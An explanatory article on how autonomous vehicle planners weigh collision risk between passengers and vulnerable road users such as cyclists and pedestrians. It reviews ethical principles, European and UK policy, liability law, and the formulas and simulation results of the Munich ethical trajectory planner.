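A driverless car with one passenger catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The gap between the cyclist's elbow and the oncoming car is 3.2 m, and the driverless car is 2 m wide with its mirrors. If it passes now, it has 1.2 m of clearance to divide between the cyclist and the oncoming car. If it waits 20 seconds, the oncoming lane will be clear.

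The risks in the table are invented and are given in expected deaths per billion such encounters. The passenger's lost time has to be converted into the same unit. Goodall quotes the US Department of Transportation's 2015 recommended values of $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time and $9.4 million for preventing one death. At those rates, 20 seconds is worth 7.4 cents, equivalent to about 8 expected deaths per billion encounters.

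| Choice | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 20 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Pass close to the oncoming car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

A designer who minimises total harm has the car pass close to the cyclist. The case for this rule is that it counts everyone equally and does the least harm overall. Most people sometimes walk or cycle and sometimes travel by car, and someone who didn't know which they would do tomorrow would have good reason to choose the lowest total. The rule already gives unprotected people some priority, because risk includes how severe the harm would be. In a Google patent that Goodall describes, the example penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100,000, compared with 20,000 for a collision with an oncoming vehicle.

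Goodall objects that choosing the lowest total can be unfair to particular people. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet, the rule would have the car hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Another patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, between a large truck and a small car. It moves away from the truck and towards the small car, since a crash with the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been asked.

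A designer who wants equal risk has the car pass close to the oncoming one, where all three people face a risk of 3. Cyclists could fairly complain about the car passing close to them instead, since they would bear five times the passenger's risk for the passenger's convenience, without having agreed to it. But few people would use equality alone, because it can rule out an option that is safer for everyone. In the table, waiting lowers the risk to 1 for the cyclist and 0 for the others, yet a designer who looks only at the differences between them would reject it because those risks are unequal.

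Under the maximin principle, the right option is the one whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad. Given the risks in the table, the car should wait, because the highest risk anyone then faces is 1. The political philosopher John Rawls made the principle famous as a way of arranging a just society. The best way to defend it on the road is to compare people's complaints one at a time. The cyclist could die, whereas each delayed passenger would lose only 20 seconds, even if there were a thousand of them.

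Maximin works poorly for very unlikely harms. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines all four approaches in one experimental planner and applies maximin to the severity of the worst possible injury, whatever its probability. Used alone, this rule would stop a car from ever passing a cyclist, because any pass could conceivably be fatal. The planner avoids this by also giving weight to the other approaches.

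Weighting by who creates the danger also implies that the car should wait, at least at first sight. The cyclist was riding legally, and the extra danger comes entirely from the decision to pass, so the passenger who benefits should bear the burden. More broadly, two cyclists who brush elbows rarely kill each other, but a car's mass and speed make the same mistake far more dangerous. Anyone who brings such a hazard onto a shared road for their own benefit should bear the burden of controlling it.

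Responsibility can also mean fault, which may change the answer. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the weight of a person's risk if that person has broken a traffic rule, but never to zero. Suppose the cyclist has no lights at dusk, so the designer halves the weight of the cyclist's risk. The close pass now totals 4.5 and waiting totals 8.5, so the car passes close to someone who is hard to see, whereas a maximin designer would still have it wait.

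The collision with the nine-year-old in Santa Monica is the clearest case against weighting by fault. The car supplied nearly all the energy in the collision, and a planner that gave her less weight because she ran into the road would contradict the Safe System approach. Weighting by which party brings the hazard fits that approach well.

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the column for the passenger's time. Without that column, waiting totals 1 and the close pass totals 7, so a designer who minimises total harm would also wait. In practice, then, much depends on whether saving one person a few seconds can justify a small risk to another person's life. Vision Zero rules out that trade, although it is routine in transport economics.

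Simulated cars tend to be cautious when researchers ignore delay or give it little weight. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a simulation with dense oncoming traffic in which the standard planner steered out to pass a cyclist, while one that also counted other people's risk stayed behind. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that a simulated car reduced total risk most effectively when it balanced everyone's risk. That car accepted slightly more risk itself, much as human drivers do.

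### The European Commission's experts

In 2019 the European Commission asked 14 specialists in ethics, law and automated driving for practical advice. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), draws on all four approaches. It sets a minimum level of safety for every group and allows extra protection for some.

Recommendation 1 requires, at minimum, that driverless vehicles not raise the rate of physical harm above that of conventional driving in comparable conditions. They also may not put any category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, at greater risk than conventional driving does. Cleaner air or shorter queues cannot make up for added injuries. The test applies separately to each new model and software update, so a company can't use a good fleet average to hide a bad release.

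The European Transport Safety Council's *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020) welcomed the report but called for a stronger baseline, with automated vehicles at least as good as most safe drivers. The difference matters to pedestrians and cyclists because the average record of all human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers. A vehicle could match that record and still hit people whom a sober, attentive driver would have avoided.

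Recommendation 5 goes beyond the minimum. Researchers would compare each group's share of harm with its share of exposure, meaning the time it spends or the distance it travels where it could be harmed. The experts suggest measuring exposure in person-hours on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2 per cent of those hours and 8 per cent of deaths, their share of deaths would be four times their share of exposure. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce that ratio, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or leaving them more room, even if other people get less room.

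Children could qualify for more margin because they move unpredictably. The experts also mention wheelchair users, blind and partially sighted people, and pedestrians in a large group, who block one another's movements and hide one another from the sensors.

The report attaches three conditions to extra protection. The vehicle must be able to detect and respond to the people concerned accurately and reliably. Evidence must show that they suffer high harm relative to their exposure. The extra protection must not raise the total harm to any other category above its current baseline.

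That last condition permits more than it seems to, because it compares outcomes with today's traffic. Suppose driverless cars would cut injuries among car occupants from 100 to 60 a year and among cyclists from 100 to 80. A more generous passing distance might change those figures to 65 and 50. Car occupants would suffer 5 more injuries than without the extra distance, but still 35 fewer than today, so the condition permits the change. It would forbid a passing distance that raised their injuries above 100.

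The experts say that giving cyclists extra space is not favouritism, because it corrects an inequality in safety, caused partly by how people drive now, without valuing a cyclist's safety more. This argument holds in the example, where 30 fewer injured cyclists outweigh 5 more injured car occupants even if every injury counts the same. It also holds where the only drawback is lost time. It fails if a designer accepts 10 extra injuries in cars to prevent 5 on bicycles, which the three conditions would still allow as long as the figure for car occupants stayed below 100. The designer is then giving cyclists more weight, and has to defend doing so on maximin grounds or because cars bring the danger.

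Recommendation 6 covers rare emergencies in which a car will certainly hit someone and its movements determine whom. The experts doubt that ethics or law could permit a car to choose a person to hit, and they note that the car would often be unsure of the outcomes. They therefore treat the emergency as the end of a long process of managing risk. They consider the outcome acceptable by default if the car followed the report's principles throughout the approach and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. An investigator would therefore look first at the car's speed and distance several seconds before the crash.

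### Ten thousand children

A group can do badly while the average improves. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding driverless car that ran a red light.

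A regulator whose only test was "safer than human drivers on average" would have to approve this fleet. Koopman expects the public would not, and he stresses that the scenario is hypothetical. Recommendation 1 would also block the fleet, because 10,000 is more than the 7,522 pedestrians of all ages whom American drivers killed in 2022.

However, if the imaginary fleet killed 7,000 children and nobody else, pedestrians as a category would be safer than today, and only children would be worse off. Recommendation 1 gives pedestrians as an example of a category but doesn't specify whether to divide them by age. How well it protects a particular group therefore depends on which categories are used.

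The thought experiment also combines several wrongs. The cars speed and run red lights, which would cause outrage whoever died, and a software update could apparently stop them from doing so. Koopman's other example removes those features, so the objection concerns only the transfer of risk from one group to another. Wealthy passengers in driverless taxis face no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 22,600 people would die, a little over half the present number, all of them outside the vehicle.

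Refusing either fleet would mean many avoidable deaths, about 30,000 a year in the first example. That would be a very strong argument for judging by the average if those fleets and today's traffic were the only options, but regulators can usually make approval depend on changes, such as lower speeds near crossings, and keep most of the benefit. Koopman therefore proposes that a vehicle meet several minimum requirements at once. Among them, it must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, and it must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. A good score on one requirement can't make up for failing another. He concedes that this may at first save somewhat fewer lives than aiming for the fewest total deaths would.

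### What the law already asks of the stronger party

Lawmakers in several countries distinguish between stronger and weaker road users, though in different ways. Britain's Highway Code has included a hierarchy of road users since January 2022. Pedestrians come first, followed by cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists, then cars and finally the heaviest vehicles. People in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger. The Code also advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 m when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph. The driverless car in the example has only 1.2 m of space to share out, so under the Code it should wait. This part of the Code is guidance, but courts can take a breach into account.

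Human drivers have to hear about such a rule before they can follow it, whereas a fleet operator can give the passing distance to every vehicle in one update. UK Parliament's *Highway Code* (2026) reports that the share of road users who said they knew at least a little about the 2022 changes rose from 36 per cent in January 2022 to 70 per cent in September 2023, after a large advertising campaign.

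Dutch and French law favours the weaker party when deciding compensation after a crash. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists except in cases of force majeure, which courts rarely accept. Dutch courts also let injured adults recover at least half their losses even if they were at fault, and children under 14 recover everything, unless the injured person acted intentionally or with extreme recklessness.

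France's Badinter law of 1985 gives injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers full compensation for bodily harm unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the crash. People under 16, over 70 or with a disability rated at 80 per cent or more lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury.

Neither country's liability rule specifies how much room a driver should leave. Both rules work by making drivers liable for damages, which a private motorist barely feels because an insurer pays. A company that runs thousands of driverless taxis would see the cost of its passing distance in its own accounts, so the same rules might influence driverless cars more than they have influenced human drivers.

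In 2017, a German government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. They prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, and a 2021 German law contains a similar ban. The commission's ban concerns choosing between victims once a crash is certain, so it leaves room for a car to give extra margin earlier, for example by slowing down 50 m before it reaches an elderly pedestrian. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the commission also held that whoever approves a technology that creates risk should bear more responsibility than someone who merely uses it.

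Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

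The word "disproportionate" makes the sixth principle weaker than both Recommendation 1, which allows no increase for any category, and the department's own explanation that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft does not define a proportionate increase or specify what being considerate involves in metres or miles per hour. The department decided against numerical targets because British fleets will at first be too small to produce reliable statistics. It set the general standard at a careful and competent human driver, which is closer to what ETSC wanted than the average driver would be.

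The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS expects the full system to be in force in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and two days later Salisbury still described the principles as a draft in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). The motor industry institute quoted there wants the principles to cover the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. This also matters for weaker parties, because a car with a badly aligned sensor may not detect a cyclist it is supposed to treat considerately.

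### Will people step out at will?

If driverless cars always stop, pedestrians may learn to walk out in front of them whenever they like. Geisslinger and colleagues mention this as a possible future problem and hope that giving less weight to the risk faced by people who break the rules will help prevent it.

Giving slightly less margin to pedestrians who step into the road probably wouldn't deter many people. Someone who steps out on purpose expects the car to stop, and won't be put off by a small change in software they can't see. The smaller margin would mainly affect people who step out by mistake, including small children and people with dementia, who can't be deterred.

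Physical limits are a better safeguard against abuse. Even a quick-reacting car needs several metres to stop from 30 km/h, so anyone who steps out closer than that risks injury. At longer distances the car can stop comfortably and the passenger loses a few seconds. On a busy shopping street those seconds could add up until driverless cars hardly moved, and the city would need signals, railings or fines, as some streets already do with human drivers. Researchers could test whether pedestrians take advantage of driverless taxis by comparing how people cross in front of them and in front of ordinary cars on the same streets.

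### Will the machines freeze?

A car that accepted no risk would never leave its parking space. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that driving always means accepting some risk of a collision.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) heard similar concerns when they interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. One warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. Another said that staying behind a slower vehicle may be safe at first but become less safe as the surrounding traffic changes. Stopping can also endanger other people. Koopman's list of hazards includes driverless taxis that stop in a traffic lane and block emergency vehicles.

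In the cyclist case, following a bicycle at 18 km/h for a kilometre takes 200 seconds, compared with 72 at 50 km/h. By the American values used earlier, avoiding that 128-second delay in each encounter is worth as much as preventing about 50 deaths per billion encounters. A vehicle designed to minimise total harm would pass long before the end of the kilometre, while one designed to follow the strictest form of maximin would stay behind the bicycle until it turned off.

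A ceiling on acceptable risk avoids both results. The car waits while every way of passing would put someone above the ceiling, and passes as soon as it can do so without exceeding it. Geisslinger and colleagues use such a limit, and in their example the car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would exceed it. They think society should decide how high the ceiling is, since it determines how much danger people will accept to get around. Giving weaker parties extra margin then means setting a lower ceiling for them, which slows the car without bringing it to a halt.

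### Sorting people by age or disability

A car that gives more room to old or disabled people first has to classify them, and some of them will resent it. A wheelchair user may not want every passing car to slow to a crawl as if they were helpless. Classification also creates a privacy problem, because a fleet that recognised disability would be recording sensitive facts about strangers who never agreed to it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn about this kind of inference in the same report where they suggest special care around wheelchair users.

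Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out age, sex and every other personal characteristic. Their planner distinguishes only between protected road users, such as people in cars, and unprotected ones. This is simple and respectful, but a single speed chosen for the average pedestrian protects older people less, because they are badly hurt at much lower speeds.

Ignoring personal features doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Goodall describes a car that leaves a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a crash, mostly heavy ones. It would collide more often with small, cheap cars, and so perhaps with poorer people, although its software contains nothing about income.

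The German ban and the French compensation law suggest that age can be used to give someone more protection, but not to decide whom to hit, because that treats one life as worth less than another. Extra protection doesn't imply this, and French law has openly granted it by age since 1985. It can still be insulting, mostly because it singles people out. A designer can often avoid that by responding to what a person is doing, for example by giving more time to anyone who is crossing slowly, whether they are 80, on crutches or carrying something heavy.

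A car can also protect frail people near schools and hospitals without identifying anyone, by driving very slowly around all such places. The simplest method is to give every pedestrian the margin that the most fragile one needs. This delays passengers the most, but it also protects people a camera would misjudge, such as a fit-looking woman of 60 with osteoporosis.

If a designer does let the car classify people, mistaking a child for an adult matters far more than mistaking a short adult for a child, because the child loses margin they needed while the adult just gets some unnecessary room. The car should therefore start with the larger margin and reduce it only when it has good evidence that the person can manage with less.

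## How can a vehicle's planner be made to give extra margin?

A driverless car leaves a cyclist more room only when its planner scores the roomier path better than the alternatives. The planner is the software that decides where the car will be over the next few seconds. It receives a map, the car's speed and position, and a forecast of where everyone nearby is heading, and it returns a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Engineers therefore have to express any principle about whom to protect as a number that the planner can compare with others several times a second.

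The experimental planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses published formulas and open code, so anyone can trace where extra margin comes from and where it gets lost. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the same planner at greater length and repeats the tests with different settings.

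### Sampling paths and scoring them

The planner describes every position by its distance along the centre line of the lane and its offset to the left or right. It picks several offsets and several speeds that the car could reach within two seconds, then joins each combination to the car's present state with a smooth curve. Five offsets and five speeds give 25 candidate trajectories. For each one, the planner estimates the risk to every road user it has detected. It sets aside candidates that the car can't physically follow, that lead to a collision or that exceed a limit on risk. It gives each remaining candidate a penalty score, and the car follows the one with the lowest score. The planner repeats the process a tenth of a second later.

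A cautious scoring formula can't help if none of the candidate paths is cautious. The two-second horizon also restricts the choice, because a car at 50 km/h covers only 28 m in that time, which may not be enough to pass a bicycle and return to its lane. Geisslinger found no significant improvement from looking further ahead, but with a horizon of only one second, the planner couldn't properly assess the risks of overtaking.

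Estimating risk raised the computing time for each candidate from 1.1 to about 2.7 milliseconds on one core of a laptop. Calculating collision probabilities and harm accounted for about 62 per cent of the increase, and checking fixed obstacles such as road boundaries accounted for another 24 per cent. The ethical formula itself accounted for about a thousandth of the increase, so a company that already calculates these risks could change how it weighs them with almost no extra computing time.

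### How likely a collision is, and how bad

For each candidate trajectory, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. To estimate the probability, it uses a neural network that predicts a road user's movement from up to two seconds of their past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network produces a two-dimensional bell curve that gives the road user's most likely position and the spread around it. The planner then calculates how much of the curve falls where the car would be.

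When someone's next move is hard to forecast, the curve of their predicted positions is wider, and more of it reaches a car passing 1.5 m away. A wobbling cyclist or a child on a scooter can therefore get more room without any rule about children, provided the forecast spread is wide enough, which it may not be. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network and found that its forecasts were often physically impossible and, for the first moments ahead, too confident. They replaced the impossible ones with a simpler calculation that assumes constant speed and turning rate.

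Geisslinger points out that risk is also underestimated because the bell curves extend past the edge of the road. This puts some of the probability where nobody will be and leaves too little on the road itself. The planner also does not account for detection errors, such as a camera misplacing the cyclist by half a metre.

The harm model starts from the change in velocity that each party would undergo. For a person or vehicle A in a collision with B, it is

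Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed before the impact and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. They are travelling in the same direction, so the square root comes to 32 km/h. The cyclist's velocity changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2. If the car instead meets an identical one head-on, also at 50 km/h, each changes by 50 km/h.

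A logistic curve, the same S-shape that fits pedestrian injuries, then converts the change in velocity into a harm value H between 0 and 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, using the probability of a serious injury as the measure of harm. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The second curve gives a higher probability of serious injury for the same change in velocity. A cyclist's risk figure is therefore higher for two reasons, the larger change in velocity and the higher curve, even before any ethical principle is applied.

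A curve fitted exactly to the crash records would have biased the planner toward hitting other cars on the passenger's side. In those records, a crash on the driver's side appears worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger. Geisslinger and colleagues made the curve symmetrical to remove most of this effect.

Each candidate now has a separate risk for every road user at every moment of the two seconds. The planner keeps only the highest value for each road user. Adding the values would count the same possible crash many times, since hitting a cyclist after 1.1 seconds and hitting the same cyclist after 1.2 seconds are largely the same crash.

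### The cap and the four costs

Before scoring candidate trajectories, the planner discards any whose risk exceeds a set cap. If every candidate exceeds the cap, the planner readmits them all and scores them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. It can therefore choose a trajectory above the cap, because a moving car must always follow some trajectory.

The total cost of an ordinary candidate is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part, with n as the number of road users, is

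J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R.

The weights w set how much each principle counts. (A preprint of the 2023 paper misprints this formula by repeating the total-risk term where the responsibility term belongs.)

The total-risk term, J_B, is the sum of everyone's risk divided by n. The equality term, J_E, is the difference in risk between two road users, averaged over all pairs. The maximin term, J_M, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that trajectory, however unlikely, raised to a power that shrinks it to roughly the size of the other terms. The responsibility term, J_R, multiplies each person's risk by a number r, between 0 and just under 1, that rises with that person's responsibility for the danger, then adds up the results.

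Since the responsibility term J_R is subtracted and has the same weight as J_B, the two combine into (w_B/n) × Σ(1 − r_i)R_i, where R_i is the risk to person i and r_i is that person's responsibility. Responsibility therefore reduces how much a person's risk counts toward the total. As long as r_i is below 1, the planner never gains by increasing the risk to someone who broke a rule. Responsibility doesn't affect the equality and maximin terms, so a cyclist riding without lights still counts in full in both.

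To decide who is responsible, the planner works out the area each road user could physically reach without breaking the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies inside a cyclist's area, the cyclist bears no responsibility for it. If it lies outside, the cyclist would have to break a rule to be there, and the cyclist's r rises. Motor vehicles also get a small r based on their mass, however well they are driven, because they bring most of the danger onto the road. This mass-based r is the only part of the formula that deliberately favours unprotected people beyond accounting for the harm they would suffer.

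### A close pass and a wide one

The terms can conflict, as in this invented example. A driverless car can pass a cyclist closely, or swing wide and come nearer to an oncoming car. Suppose hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist harm of 0.6, and hitting the oncoming car would cause harm of 0.5 to the people in each car. If the close pass has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, the cyclist's risk is 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012. All the risks are far higher than on a real road, to keep the decimals short.

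| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| Risk to the oncoming car | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Risk to the vehicle itself | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Total risk | 0.0014 | 0.0023 |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.00073 | 0.00047 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The close pass has the lower total risk, but the wide pass spreads risk more equally. The maximin term is the same for both, because either pass could end with the car hitting the cyclist and the term doesn't account for the higher probability of that on the close pass. Applying maximin to risk instead of harm would favour the wide pass, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.0010.

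The choice therefore depends on the weights. If total risk and equality count equally, the close pass wins narrowly. The planner chooses the wide pass only if equality has at least an eighth more weight than total risk. The responsibility that motor vehicles carry for their mass is too small to change this. The total-risk term alone would favour the wide pass only if that responsibility exceeded 0.5, so that the people in the cars counted for less than half.

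With a cap of 0.0011 on each person's risk, the planner needs no weights to choose the wide pass, because the close pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.0012. But the wide pass lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.0009 while raising the risk to the people in the two cars by 0.0018. A cap of 0.0009 would rule out both passes and keep the car behind the bicycle, which is probably the best result if the delay is short.

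Unlike the simplified example, the real planner keeps the car's risk from the cyclist separate from its risk from the oncoming car when it compares pairs. The car is involved in every collision the planner considers, while each other road user is involved in only one. If the planner added up the car's risks first, the car would look worse off than everyone else, and the equality term would protect its passengers at other people's expense.

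### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some are recordings of real traffic in Europe, the United States and China, and others were built by hand to be difficult. The researchers compared their ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

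Most risks in the simulation were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed others to clearly less risk, especially vulnerable road users. Those users still faced the highest risks because a collision would hurt them more.

The evidence for the ethical planner was weaker in the simulated accidents than in its risk estimates. Harm to other road users, including vulnerable ones, was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, and lower under both than under the standard planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Harm in accidents is the better test, because a planner can lower its own risk estimates without protecting anyone.

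The simulations also left out the responsibility term. The simulated road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, so a driver behind it will run into it at low speed instead of braking. All responsibility for avoiding a crash therefore falls on the planner, regardless of who would be to blame on a real road. Neither publication reports test results for the part of the formula that gives less weight to rule-breakers and heavy vehicles.

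The thesis reports a second run that took its weights from a survey. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways to divide risk between people labelled only Person 1 and Person 2. Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, leaving 247 participants, mostly men in their twenties and mostly German. Their average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Some mix of the three principles could exactly reproduce the answers of about four in five participants, compared with 7 per cent for random answers. None of the questions mentioned a cyclist or a car, so the survey shows how people divide risk between strangers, but not whether they would give an unprotected person more protection.

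The table gives the harm from all accidents in the second run. The original results combine harm to vulnerable users with harm to people in other vehicles, so the third column was calculated by subtraction.

| What the planner minimised | Own vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
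| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Mix with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Here the mixed planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable users as the selfish one (1.50 against 3.41). Harm is measured as the estimated probability of serious injury, so these totals are the expected number of serious injuries across all 2,000 scenarios. Two collisions could account for the whole difference, and the first run, with different weights, found little difference, so this result is a weak basis for a firm conclusion.

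Nearly all of the protection came from counting everyone's risk. The planner that minimised total risk did almost as well for vulnerable users as the mix did, at 1.58 against 1.50. The equality term protected them best, but compared with minimising total risk, it avoided 0.69 serious injuries among vulnerable users and added about 6 among people in vehicles. A designer who gives unprotected people extra weight may accept some additional injuries in vehicles, but almost nine for each one avoided is hard to defend.

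The maximin planner did little better than the planner with no risk term. Because it ignores probability, it can choose a path where a crash is likely over one where a slightly worse crash is possible but would almost never happen. This is a fault in how the planner translates the maximin principle, which in ethics concerns how badly off someone ends up. A designer could correct it by applying the rule to risk instead of to severity alone.

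Some of the mixed planner's benefit to vulnerable users may have come from shifting harm to people in other cars. Their harm was 4.23, about a third higher than the 3.16 under the selfish planner. The wide pass in the invented example likewise shifts danger from the cyclist to the people in both cars. Harm to people in other cars was still well below the 8.63 under the planner that ignored risk. If that planner resembled today's traffic, the result could satisfy the European experts' condition that nobody end up worse off than today. But the resemblance is not a safe assumption, since the winning entries in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36 per cent of the hardest scenarios in one phase and 50 per cent in the other.

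### Risk as the other driver sees it

A car approaching from a cyclist's blind spot may have a clear view of the cyclist, who has no idea it is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should estimate each party's risk separately, because the parties differ in how well they can predict each other and how badly they would be hurt. They criticize the Munich planner for using only its own view of the risk. They are right about prediction, but they also write that the planner ignores differences in severity, which its harm model includes through mass and the separate curve for unprotected people.

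Researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. When the planner counted the risk to others, they repeated the run with other road users who could predict the car's behaviour well, moderately or badly. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent.

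These figures don't show that the method protects cyclists or pedestrians. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 took place at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge and 65 on an American highway. The descriptions mention only vehicles as the other road users, although the drawing that explains the idea includes a cyclist. The severity formula also worked in much the same way from both views, so most of the difference between them came from how predictable the car was. Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a larger difference with a better severity model, which is plausible because a cyclist and a van differ far more than two cars do.

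In one merging scenario, the balanced planner sped up and took a narrow gap when others could predict it well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they couldn't. A similar rule could help people who are less able to notice a vehicle, such as a blind pedestrian or a child looking the other way. It would need a reliable estimate of what each person has noticed, but Tolksdorf and colleagues set those estimates by hand because models for them barely exist.

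The lower risk didn't always come with more distance. At the T-junction, the selfish car was on average 4.10 m from the nearest vehicle, measured between centres, and the balanced car was between 4.10 and 4.24 m away. Much of the balanced car's benefit probably came from timing, since in the illustrated example it waited for an oncoming vehicle before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned first. The balanced car also travelled about 1 per cent less far in the same time, a small loss for its passenger.

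The planner that counted only other people's risk did worst overall. It put its own car at much greater risk without consistently lowering other people's risk below what the balanced planner achieved, and at the T-junction it was closer to other vehicles, at 3.6 to 4.0 m. A planner that ignores risk to its own car has less reason to keep clear of oncoming traffic, and any resulting crash involves both parties. A planner therefore doesn't have to disregard its passengers to give a weaker party extra margin.

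### Setting weights or setting limits

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a critical comment on the Munich planner, published in the same journal. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, some of the planner's principles are taken out of their original context and may directly oppose one another. The close and wide passes show such a conflict between total risk and equality. Geisslinger and colleagues could reply that the weights exist to resolve these conflicts, but then the whole moral decision lies in choosing the weights, and they leave that choice to society. A survey average doesn't settle it. Geisslinger describes the survey average as a compromise rather than a consensus, because a consensus is an opinion every member of a group shares.

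Weights also make a person's safety depend on how much of a hurry the passenger is in. In one simulation from the thesis, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. Without a cap on risk, the car overtook. The further its speed fell below the target, the more risk it accepted to get back up to speed, which left the scooter rider less margin. With risk capped at one in ten million, the same planner with the same weights stayed behind the scooter.

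In the 2,000 scenarios, adding a cap to the mixed planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 at the best setting, one in 100,000. With a stricter cap of one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger explains that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes in a simulation where other drivers never react, so the stricter cap might work better in real traffic.

A limit without a risk term in the score worked less well. As the limit became stricter, average risk first fell and then rose, probably because in many difficult moments no candidate met the limit and nothing in the score favored the least dangerous one. The planner needs a weighted risk term as well as a limit for these moments, when the weaker party is also in most danger.

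The cap was the same for everyone, so it made the driving safer in general but hardly changed how harm was divided between the car, other vehicles and vulnerable users. A lower cap for unprotected people would give them extra margin directly. In the invented example, a limit of 0.0005 for the cyclist and 0.0011 for people in cars would allow the wide pass and rule out the close one, however late the passenger was. Separate caps weren't part of the Munich tests, so their effect on real trade-offs is unknown.

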